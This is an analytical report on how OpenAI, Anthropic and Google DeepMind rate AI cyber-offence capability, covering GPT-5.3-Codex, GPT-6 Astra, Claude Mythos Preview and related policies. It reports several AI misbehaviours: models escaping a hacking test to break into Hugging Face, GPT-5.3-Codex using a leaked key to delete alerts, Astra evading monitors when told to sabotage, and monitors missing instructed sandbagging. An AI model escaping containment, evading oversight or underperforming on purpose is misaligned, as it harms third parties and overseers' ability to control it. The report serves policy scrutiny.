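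GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three. The table compares it with its predecessor and includes results from Irregular, a security firm that tested the model for OpenAI.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex (below High) | GPT-5.3-Codex (treated as High) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI's cyber range | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |
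| Irregular: network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% |

The clearest advance was on the cyber range. In one scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of it, work out how it functioned and break in. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed, but GPT-5.3-Codex did it without that help. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds once in 16 attempts, so a pass is weak evidence that it can succeed reliably.

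The evidence on consistency is weaker. OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High because it was not consistent enough, yet the two models were only three percentage points apart on CVE-Bench, the test meant to measure consistency. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the newer model succeeded in only about three more of the 102 attempts. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. If this result decided the classification, a rerun might have put both models on the same side of the High threshold.

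OpenAI also had to judge whether some successes were genuine. In a scenario about evading detection, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms and the system locked it out. It then found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log, used it to delete the alerts and retrieved the flag. After OpenAI fixed the problem, the model tried similar tricks and failed, and OpenAI recorded the scenario as a failure. Real attackers look for carelessly stored keys, so someone else might have counted the success. The holistic clause leaves such decisions about test quality to OpenAI.

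Irregular's results suggest a lower estimate of the model's ability. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench. It often started plausibly, but lost track of the attack across stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. Irregular considered the model "materially similar" to its two predecessors and described High as a "conservative deployment posture". The comparison is imperfect because Irregular ran the new model with OpenAI's own tools and the older ones with a different set.

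OpenAI published Irregular's scores and still declined to rule High out. It could have used the holistic clause to rule High out, arguing that a model unable to complete a realistic operation does not remove the bottlenecks that hold attackers back. OpenAI's own range had no defenders to interrupt the attack, and CVE-Bench covers only web applications. Declining to rule High out was the safer choice if OpenAI turned out to be wrong.

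OpenAI described strong results on all three automated tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High, which made a firm finding unlikely. A model that fails any of them is therefore below High, but passing all three doesn't show that a model is High. For that, OpenAI would need other evidence, such as successful attacks on well-defended systems. Taken literally, "necessary" also limits the freedom in the holistic clause, because a model that failed one benchmark would stay below High even if experts had watched it do something alarming.

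OpenAI says the SAG found the model's safeguards sufficient, but says only that "we" decided to treat the model as High. For earlier models, it reports that both the SAG and leadership reviewed the results. The finding on safeguards also took judgment, because red-teamers had spent 1,375 hours testing and found six jailbreaks that defeated one of the main monitoring systems on every example they tried. OpenAI considered the remaining risk acceptable because such jailbreaks are hard to find, other layers of monitoring might still catch the user, and it expected to fix publicly known ones quickly.

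The designation also exposed an ambiguity in the rule that large-scale internal use of a High cyber model requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had meant the rule to apply only to models that can also act independently over long periods, and that it would clarify the wording. That reading later became part of a legal dispute over the release.

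OpenAI then extended the High safeguards beyond programming models with GPT-5.4 Thinking. In August, it used the "cannot rule out" wording again, for Astra and the Critical threshold, without mentioning the SAG or naming anyone who had made the decision.

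## How did OpenAI conclude that GPT-6 Astra was Critical?

During August 2026, OpenAI went from being unsure whether Astra was Critical to firmly concluding that it was. Some work on the model stopped and restarted during the same period. The table shows OpenAI's verdicts alongside what happened to that work.

| Date in 2026 | Verdict on cyber capability | What happened to the models |
|---|---|---|
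| Before 7 August | None yet on Astra | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks after a break-in at Hugging Face |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical | It pauses work on Astra that does not meet new security requirements |
| 28 August | No change | It restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | Astra meets Critical | Some smaller experimental runs stay on hold |
| 3 September | OpenAI repeats the finding in the system card | Release begins |
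| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are High, below Critical | OpenAI releases both |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol meet Critical | OpenAI publishes their system card |

Shortly before the August statement, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model due to hacking concerns* (2026), OpenAI did not find out until a week later. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI has since deactivated. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI had just learned that its test environments could not hold a less capable model.

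OpenAI reached the "cannot rule out" verdict on the night of 6 August and published it the next day. It included no scores, so outsiders could not check the verdict, although waiting for presentable evidence would have delayed the warning. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported the doubt as a finding, describing Astra as having "reached critical hacking abilities". OpenAI did not assert this until September.

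### What the benchmark scores could show

The first result OpenAI gave in September was a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test that uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and has five attempts to produce a working exploit. An attempt earns full marks if the model manages to run code of its own choosing, and part marks for lesser progress. A score of 100% means Astra earned full marks at least once on every flaw, which it did even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

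This is weak evidence for Critical because the flaws were already public, while the relevant part of the threshold concerns zero-days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the test covers the V8 engine, not a complete browser with all its layers of protection.

OpenAI also suspects that Astra had seen some of these flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. A real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, but the score doesn't show how often Astra relied on memory. ExploitGym, a larger benchmark that OpenAI also ran, counts an exploit only if a judge confirms that it used the intended flaw.

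OpenAI therefore built a private replacement from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra's success rate on these was 31.5%. The fall from 100% doesn't measure how much Astra had memorised, because the two figures are not comparable. The 31.5% is presumably an average over repeated attempts, since 31.5% of 20 is 6.3, which is not a whole number of flaws, whereas ExploitBench scores count the best of five attempts. The recent flaws may also be harder.

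While working on the replacement set, Astra found and used two zero-days, although the task was to exploit known flaws. These discoveries are more relevant to the Critical threshold than the score is, but they come from a single test and cannot show what Astra would do across many systems.

The published results for the replacement set come from Daybreak Blue, a version for vetted defenders that refuses far fewer cyber requests than the public one. It still refuses some, so a version that refused none might have scored higher.

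Two further tests reduce the worry about memorised answers. Sandbox Bench, which OpenAI wrote itself, has 22 challenges involving software of the kind it uses internally, and all but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. OpenAI says it does not rely on this software alone for security and surrounds it with stronger barriers, so these were not hardened targets in the threshold's sense. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, which is only preparation for an attack. Astra solved 99.2% of its 262 challenges within four tries, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The programs came from private developers, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them before.

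When Astra's results came in, no published score separated High from Critical, so OpenAI had to judge the evidence as a whole. OpenAI publishes indicative thresholds for its biology tests, such as 0.60 on a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, but none for its cyber tests. It had also retired two of the tests behind February's High designation, its internal capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, because they had become saturated.

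### Attacks on a real browser and a real operating system

The strongest evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI's security experts set Astra against widely used, hardened software. The experts could intervene only for safety and to validate results, whereas in most AI-assisted security research a human expert suggests where to look and stops the model from following dead ends. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and builds, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (helper agents that work in parallel).

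One target was a browser. After 29 hours, Astra had found several zero-days and built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. This second success makes the result persuasive, because the first had a milder form of the weakness in Claude Opus 4.6's Firefox exploits, which had worked only in a test environment without the sandbox.

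The other target was an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the rest of the machine. Within 12 hours, Astra had an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that Astra had combined multiple flaws to do this. In the system card two days later, it wrote that Astra had found multiple flaws but used one of them to finish the exploit. The exploit worked either way, but a specialist would want to know which description is correct in order to judge how difficult the attack was.

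OpenAI withholds the names of both products because some systems may still lack patches. That is a good reason, but it means outsiders can't judge how well defended the targets were. OpenAI also mentions "several" evaluations of this kind but describes the outcomes of only two, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra beat every target it tried or only two out of, say, eight, which would be much less impressive.

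Irregular, the security firm that had seen GPT-5.3-Codex fail all of its multi-stage attack scenarios, also tested Astra. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, which involve real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One would let someone without an account read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges.

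Irregular's findings fit poorly with OpenAI's account of a hardened browser and a hardened kernel, but they may not contradict it. The two companies could mean different things by "hardened", and OpenAI let Astra work on the browser for 41 hours in total. But Irregular is the only outside tester whose cyber capability results OpenAI cites for the Critical rating, and those results support a weaker claim than OpenAI's.

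### Which of the two conditions did Astra meet?

OpenAI's summary of its verdict closely follows the condition about zero-day exploits, though OpenAI doesn't say whether Astra met that condition or the one about carrying out whole attacks from a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, telling reporters that Astra can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step".

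That summary is looser than the threshold. It uses "well-protected" instead of "hardened" and omits "real-world critical" and "all severity levels". It also refers only to working without step-by-step guidance, which a model could do while still needing some human intervention. The evidence therefore has to be compared with the threshold's original wording.

The published results support most of the zero-day condition. Astra found unknown flaws and built working exploits for them in a test designed to keep human expertise out. The request to adapt the browser attack was a kind of intervention, but it contained no hint about how to do it. OpenAI does not directly discuss "all severity levels", but escaping a browser's sandbox is among the most serious things an exploit can do, and a model that can build such an exploit can presumably build less serious ones.

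It is less clear whether the targets were "critical systems". A popular browser and an operating system easily qualify if the phrase means software that many other activities depend on, but if it means the systems that run power stations, hospitals and banks, OpenAI has published no successful attack on one. OpenAI lists three catastrophic scenarios for Astra: a self-spreading exploit against a widely used system, disruption of industrial equipment or other critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. The browser and kernel results are most relevant to the first scenario, but neither attack spreads by itself. The browser attack requires someone to open a file, and the kernel attack requires an account on the machine.

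The word "many" required the most judgment. OpenAI describes two hardened targets, and Irregular adds several kinds of product that it did not consider fully hardened. Because two is not many, OpenAI had to infer that a model able to defeat two such heavily defended programs within days, without expert help, could defeat many others. This is a sensible inference, because browsers and kernels receive far more scrutiny than most software. But someone who counted only demonstrated cases could have accepted every result and still concluded that the model was not yet Critical.

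The evidence for the whole-attack condition is weaker. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts, 32 percentage points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI doesn't claim that the scenarios involved hardened targets or that Astra's strategies were novel. Astra also succeeded in only 52% of attempts at Irregular's challenges on evading detection, about the same as GPT-5.3-Codex in February, and an attacker who is detected may be stopped before completing the attack. The AI Security Institute's tests on a simulated company network are more relevant to this condition, but they took place in December, three months after the verdict.

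The evidence makes a good case that Astra met the zero-day condition, if one accepts the generalisation from two targets to many. The commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* ranks the Critical verdict first among its claims by confidence, even though it rejects several of OpenAI's reassurances about the model's behaviour.

### Below the line in September, above it in November

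On 22 September, OpenAI released two cheaper models from the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and placed both below Critical. Comparing Sol with Astra gives some idea of where OpenAI sets the threshold for Critical.

| Test | GPT-6 Sol (below Critical) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 81.7% | 100% |
| Private set of 20 recent V8 flaws | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| SEC-bench Pro (finding flaws in browser engines) | 66.3% | 85.4% |
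| Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

The relative gaps between the models are widest on the two private tests, where memorised answers help least. On the public benchmarks alone, the models might have seemed similarly capable.

OpenAI based the finding for Sol and Luna on automated tests and on Sol's similarity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already placed below Critical. It does not report having either model spend days attacking a real browser or kernel, a test it did run on Astra. It says the Safety Advisory Group made the recommendation for these two models, but for Astra's capability verdict it writes only "we determined".

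A model that fails tests on purpose lowers its own scores. This could in principle lead to a false finding of "below Critical", but it cannot explain why Astra was rated Critical. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning detected this in fewer than 11% of cases. OpenAI reports no sign that GPT-6 Sol underperformed on purpose.

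Eight weeks later, the next Sol model reached the Critical threshold. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol meet it. OpenAI described them as its most capable released models for cybersecurity. It also found that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted how they refuse high-risk requests.

In the new system card, OpenAI separates the tests that informed its Critical assessment from those it includes only for information, so readers can ask why some tests did not count. The cyber section of the Astra card did not separate them.

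### Did OpenAI have to halt development?

OpenAI still released Astra after the Critical verdict, but in response it restricted what most people received. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got the model first and that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue access, the model completed 92%.

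OpenAI's actions are harder to reconcile with the halt clause, which requires it to stop further development until it has specified a Critical standard of protection. OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, and it does not mention the clause in its September announcement or in the system card's account of Astra's safeguards. Whether it complied depends on what counts as specifying a standard and on when the duty to halt began.

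Under the heading "Safeguards required for critical capabilities" in the announcement, OpenAI sets two aims for its safeguards. They must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra against hardened critical systems, and they must quickly detect and contain serious harm that the model might cause by acting without authorisation. The system card lists the controls that OpenAI introduced in August for internal work, along with the tests of the model's behaviour required before employees can use it.

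These statements describe what OpenAI wants and what it did, but not how well the controls must work. That omission matters for monitoring, because OpenAI reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers tell it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI released the model anyway, pointing out that these results come largely from tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than its predecessor. That may well be reasonable, but without a stated standard, nobody outside the company knows what result would have stopped the release.

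OpenAI does not appear to have published a separate Critical standard. The framework update it had planned would have been the natural place for one. But the clause only requires OpenAI to specify a standard, which it could do in an internal document. It probably had something like this by late August, because it refers to "higher bars" for its training environments and to new requirements it put in place before restarting work.

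The pauses were partial and had different causes. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped certain training runs for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI attributes this pause to the break-in, so the pause is poor evidence that the company was following the halt clause. The 7 August pause covered only work that did not meet the new security requirements. OpenAI held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. These runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, were for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI restarted the large one on 28 August.

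The restart came four days before OpenAI declared Astra Critical. If the duty to halt begins only with a firm finding, OpenAI can argue that its new requirements already existed by then, so it had no reason to halt. This reading is defensible, but it would let a company avoid halting by withholding the finding until its new rules were ready. If the duty begins as soon as OpenAI cannot rule out Critical, the company appears to have continued some development for up to three weeks before its requirements were complete, which the clause does not allow. In OpenAI's favour, it tightened its controls and paused some work while it was still unsure whether Astra was Critical, when the first reading did not require a halt.

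The halt clause requires work to stop until OpenAI has decided what protection would be enough, but OpenAI has explained its compliance as a duty to protect the model while work continues. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that the framework requires safeguards even for internal use, and that it paused non-compliant work until it could make that work comply. OpenAI may still have satisfied the halt clause, but outsiders can't tell without seeing its internal requirements and the date it adopted them.

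## How does Anthropic judge cyber capability without a formal cyber threshold?

Anthropic cannot face the same dispute over a halt clause, because no level of hacking ability obliges it to halt anything. It still makes decisions about cyber risk. In 2026 it withheld its strongest hacking model from the general public, and later it postponed the release of newer models. But its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the first model on cyber grounds, and contains no cyber standard for judging the later postponement.

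### How cyber dropped out of the policy

Anthropic once planned to set a cyber threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect that May, had two lists of dangerous abilities. The first contained formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. The second was for abilities that seemed serious enough to investigate but for which Anthropic could not yet define a threshold, and its only entry was "Cyber Operations".

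Anthropic defined the entry as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples included discovering new chains of zero-day exploits and orchestrating large intrusions that are hard to detect. It did not set a threshold because it was unsure where one should lie and which safeguards should follow. It also thought stronger safeguards might be unnecessary, for instance because defenders could use the same abilities. In the meantime, it promised to consult cyber experts, run specialised tests, document notable results, and consider giving advanced cyber abilities to some users before others. It aimed to work out a threshold for a future version.

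Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version has no formal cyber threshold. The table in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has only the four rows on weapons, misalignment and automated research, and the second list is gone. The changelog records revisions to the weapons and research thresholds since February but nothing about cyber, so the cyber entry was probably dropped in the rewrite. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as current.

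Anthropic does not explain in version 3.4 of its policy or the changelog why there is no formal cyber threshold. One possible reason is that the policy now uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms on the scale of "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". That is a higher bar than OpenAI's, and a very damaging cyberattack could fall short of it. Anthropic also says it wants to keep the policy focused on its most central measures and address legal requirements in separate documents.

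This reason is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic has told lawmakers. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that in June 2026 the company proposed a law on advanced AI that named four categories of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities, loss of control over autonomous systems, and AI that automates its own development. Three of these roughly match rows in Anthropic's own table, but version 3.4, published a month later, still had no row for discovery of software vulnerabilities.

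A cyber row would also have weaker consequences today than in 2025. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and commits only to the plans. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Adding a cyber threshold to the current table would therefore lead to a public discussion of whether a model had crossed it, along with some planned protections, but no automatic halt.

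### Who decides, and how far the process reaches

Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report then goes to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the policy. Together they make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or release that follow from it.

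The RSO therefore has more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only recommend. But the policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between the RSO and the chief executive. The RSO also interprets the policy and receives reports of possible violations, so one person can help make a decision and then judge whether it followed the policy. Anthropic limits this somewhat by letting staff report violations to other people, including a board member when the complaint is about the RSO.

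The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have less influence over individual decisions. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the RSO had to tell both bodies about a decision to release a model "before moving forward". Under version 3.4, they share their decision promptly after approving a Risk Report. The two bodies have to approve the report only when the argument about competitors' models, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, plays a major role. Questions of interpretation go to the RSO, presumably including whether that argument played a major role. The Trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report.

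Most of these rules depend on the four listed risks. The table below covers a hypothetical model that is far better at hacking than its predecessors but no more dangerous in any of those four ways.

| Rule in version 3.4 | What triggers it | Would hacking ability alone trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular Risk Report | Three to six months since the last one | The report covers every publicly released model, but Anthropic need not include cyber among the threats |
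| Extra analysis of a publicly released model | The model is significantly more capable than those whose listed risks Anthropic has analysed | Perhaps, if better hacking counts as greater capability |
| Extra analysis of a model used internally | Significantly greater risk from misalignment or automated research | No |
| Promises to delay in certain competitive situations | A model that reaches the threshold for automated AI research | No |
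| Approval by the board and the Trust | Marginal risk analysis plays a major role | Only if Anthropic relies on that argument |
| Freedom to pause or restrict a model | Anthropic's own judgment | Anthropic may act but does not have to |

A real model would rarely fit this description, because a model that is good at hacking can also do more damage if it misbehaves. Cyber evidence can therefore enter a Risk Report as evidence about misalignment. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of one risk, which includes models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent incidents in which its models had carried out cyberattacks during tests.

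SC Media calls this risk "Threat Model 2", but the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives misalignment in high-stakes settings as the first threat model, so the description is more reliable than the number. Either way, the change concerned what the models might do on their own, whereas a cyber threshold for misuse would address how much they could help a human attacker.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

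Anthropic made a notable decision about cyber capability in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations. The evidence was the model's record of finding vulnerabilities rather than a benchmark score. The Next Web reports that, by Anthropic's account, the model found thousands of high-severity ones, including some in every major operating system and browser.

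This evidence can be compared with the zero-day condition in OpenAI's Critical threshold, which Mythos Preview never had to meet. Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in more products than the two hardened targets OpenAI described for GPT-6 Astra, so its evidence on the "many" part of the condition was arguably better. But the condition also requires working exploits, and a count of vulnerabilities does not show how many the model could exploit. OpenAI's reviewers would have needed that evidence to reach a verdict.

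Anthropic only had to decide who should have access to the model, which it could do without settling that question. Finding many serious flaws is already strong evidence for that decision. If a model can find thousands of them, giving it to everyone at once could help attackers find some before the maintainers release fixes. The discoveries also come close to the first example of a dangerous cyber ability that Anthropic gave in 2025, which was discovering "novel zero-day exploit chains".

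Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) explains that the company blocks most cyber work on its general models, while giving defenders separate access, because hacking skills serve both attackers and defenders. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software. It based its restrictions on who would use the model and for what, so it did not need to find that the model had reached a particular level of cyber capability.

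The October account says that "we" enabled this access, without attributing the decision to the chief executive, the RSO or anyone else. The chief executive and the RSO make the final decision on release plans that follow from a Risk Report, but a restriction based only on cyber risk does not have to go through that procedure. The board and the Trust had no guaranteed vote either.

In version 3.1 of the policy, which took effect on 2 April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could take measures such as pausing development even where the policy did not require them, and said this had already been true of version 3.0. Anthropic could therefore restrict Mythos Preview without breaking or changing any rule. It could also have released the model to everyone without crossing a cyber threshold, and it could lift the restriction at any time.

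### Sorting users and requests

By October, Anthropic had turned restricted access into a standing arrangement. Security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access, depending on their work. All three included the company's most capable models, among them Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer of the automated filters that block cyber requests. Everyone else could use models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 with those filters on. Version 2.2 had mentioned tiered access as something to consider while Anthropic worked out a threshold, but Anthropic had still not set one.

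Anthropic also sorts requests into four categories, which SecurityBrief New Zealand lists as prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The filters allow, monitor or block a request depending on its category. Anthropic explained this system when it made Fable 5 available again after the US government forced it to withdraw the model in June.

This approach suits cybersecurity better than a single line between safe and dangerous models. A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang may want the same exploit, and evaluators can't distinguish the two by testing the model. If a company applied the same restrictions to every model above a certain capability level, it would deny defenders the tools they need to repair their systems.

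But Anthropic still has to decide how strong safeguards such as access tiers and filters should be for a given model, which depends partly on how capable the model is. The filters also get in the way of legitimate programming, so Anthropic must have judged that its general models were good enough at hacking to justify blocking most cyber work. Outsiders can see the restriction but not the capability finding that led to it. They also have no settled way to describe how badly the filters fail, since Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed framework for rating the severity of a jailbreak. It has published a draft framework and asked for criticism.

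### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic used its discretion again in the autumn. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had postponed a public release to give its researchers six more weeks to develop protections. Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

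Amodei explained that the company's misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic also held back full internal use of a frontier model while it tested the model further and improved its monitoring. Misuse classifiers cover more than hacking, so this was not purely a cyber decision, though Johnson gives hacking as an example of the unauthorised actions that an inadequately protected model might take.

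As with a formal threshold, Anthropic reasons that a more capable model needs better protection, and it waits until that protection is ready. However, it has not published how capable the model must be or how good the protection must become. Its policy sets a minimum for chemical and biological misuse, where classifiers must be at least as robust as the first ones it introduced for that purpose, but sets none for cyber misuse. If Anthropic releases the delayed models in January, outsiders will be able to see that it waited, but not whether the improved classifiers meet the standard that the old ones failed.

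Amodei seems to regard this approach as unfinished. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he sets out principles for a law on advanced AI and describes Anthropic's recent measures as first steps towards following them voluntarily, which the company hopes "to formalize over time". He also writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and for cyber, Anthropic's policy relies on the company being willing.

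### The separate document for California

Anthropic does cover cyber in another document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. It published the framework in response to California's law on frontier AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. It sets out tiers for evaluating how capable models are in each category and describes how Anthropic works to reduce the risks.

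Anthropic does grade its models on cyber ability, but in the compliance framework it wrote to satisfy the law. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and Anthropic describes it as a statement of best practice that may go beyond what the law requires or otherwise differ from it. On cyber, the voluntary policy is less demanding than the compliance framework. Both documents mentioned cyber operations in the first weeks of 2026, but since the February rewrite only the compliance framework has had a place for rating them.

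OpenAI also has two documents, but it defines Critical in nearly the same way in both, so readers can infer a good deal about a model's status under one from a finding under the other. At Anthropic, a model could move up a cyber tier in the compliance framework without reaching any threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. In its announcement of the framework, Anthropic does not mention a cyber tier at which it must stop developing or releasing a model.

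When it published the framework, Anthropic argued that the new law would keep companies from abandoning their safety practices "quietly" as models improved or competition grew. Anthropic's removal of the cyber entry from its voluntary policy two months later is a small example of that problem. The new policy was public, but its changelog described version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite, so readers would have to compare it with the old version to notice that the entry was missing.

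### Is Anthropic right to do without a threshold?

One argument for Anthropic's approach is that a threshold chosen too early may be set at the wrong level. The first version of Anthropic's policy, for example, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive independently. In October 2024, the company downgraded it to a checkpoint that prompted more testing, because it no longer thought those abilities, at the level it had first considered, called for stronger protections. Cyber thresholds may be even harder to set, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in February 2026 that setting and evaluating them can be challenging.

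Anthropic's decisions also count in its favour. It restricted Mythos Preview even though no threshold required it to, while OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after declaring that the model met the highest level in its framework. The comparison is not entirely fair to OpenAI, which had strengthened its safeguards and limited Astra's most powerful cyber abilities to vetted users. Still, it shows that having a threshold does not by itself make a company more cautious. A company's response to crossing one matters more, and Anthropic has twice accepted delays or restrictions that probably cost it money.

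But when a company relies on discretion, a good record depends on who makes the decisions and what pressures they face. Commitments matter most when they are hard to keep, for example when a competitor has just released a similar model. Without a cyber threshold, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions under such pressure, and nobody could show that it had broken its policy on that point. Employees can report violations, and Anthropic commissions an outside check of its procedures about once a year, but neither helps much when there is no rule to violate. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues more broadly that flexibility is the new policy's fundamental design principle, and that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

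Anthropic has also given up a useful rule about uncertainty. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold, even without a firm finding. The rule never applied to cyber, because cyber had no threshold. If it had applied, Anthropic would have had to either explain publicly why Mythos Preview was clearly below the threshold or adopt the required protections.

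The difficulty of defining a cyber threshold is not a strong reason for leaving it out, because Anthropic has kept other thresholds that are just as hard to define. It revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The threshold was still useful while its wording was unsettled. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the version then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Because of that doubt, it had already committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

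A cyber threshold could work the same way. It need not determine who may use a model, so Anthropic could keep its access tiers and its separate treatment of defenders. It could also leave some room for disagreement. But Anthropic would have to say whether it thinks a model has reached the threshold, thinks it has not, or cannot rule it out, and explain why. That is a modest demand, since Anthropic already grades cyber ability for California and has asked lawmakers to treat the same risk as catastrophic.

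## How does Google DeepMind move from an early warning to a verdict?

Unlike Anthropic, Google DeepMind has a formal cyber threshold, a Critical Capability Level (CCL) called "Cyber uplift level 1". It also has an alert threshold a little below the CCL. A model that reaches the alert threshold may not have reached the CCL, so Google's staff have to judge how close it is, and what happens next depends on their judgment.

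### From a test result to a judgment of distance

Google runs a full "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. The main tests are early warning evaluations, which Google builds around the attack scenarios it considers most likely to lead to severe harm. Testers try to give the model the tools and computing power that a real attacker probably would. Google acknowledges that other people may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do, so the tests have to be conservative.

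Later versions of the same model get a lighter check. After a further round of training, Google compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed, on measures such as size and general benchmark scores. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and the increase could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. To judge the second condition, Google must form a view of the new version's cyber risk before fully assessing it. It may run some of its automated early warning tests to inform that view, but it does not have to.

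The alert threshold can be a test score, but it may also draw on expert assessments and other information, whereas OpenAI's indicative thresholds are scores fixed in advance. Google's approach lets a specialist raise the alarm after seeing a model do something that no test measures. But it also means experts can disagree about whether a model has reached the alert threshold, while with a fixed score they can disagree only about what the result means.

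Once a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses its "proximity" to the CCL and the risk it poses, involving internal and external experts "as needed". Google decides when they are needed, so it could finish this stage without consulting any outsiders. The framework sets no rule for combining the evidence and no deadline for the assessment, although Google must normally complete it before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company.

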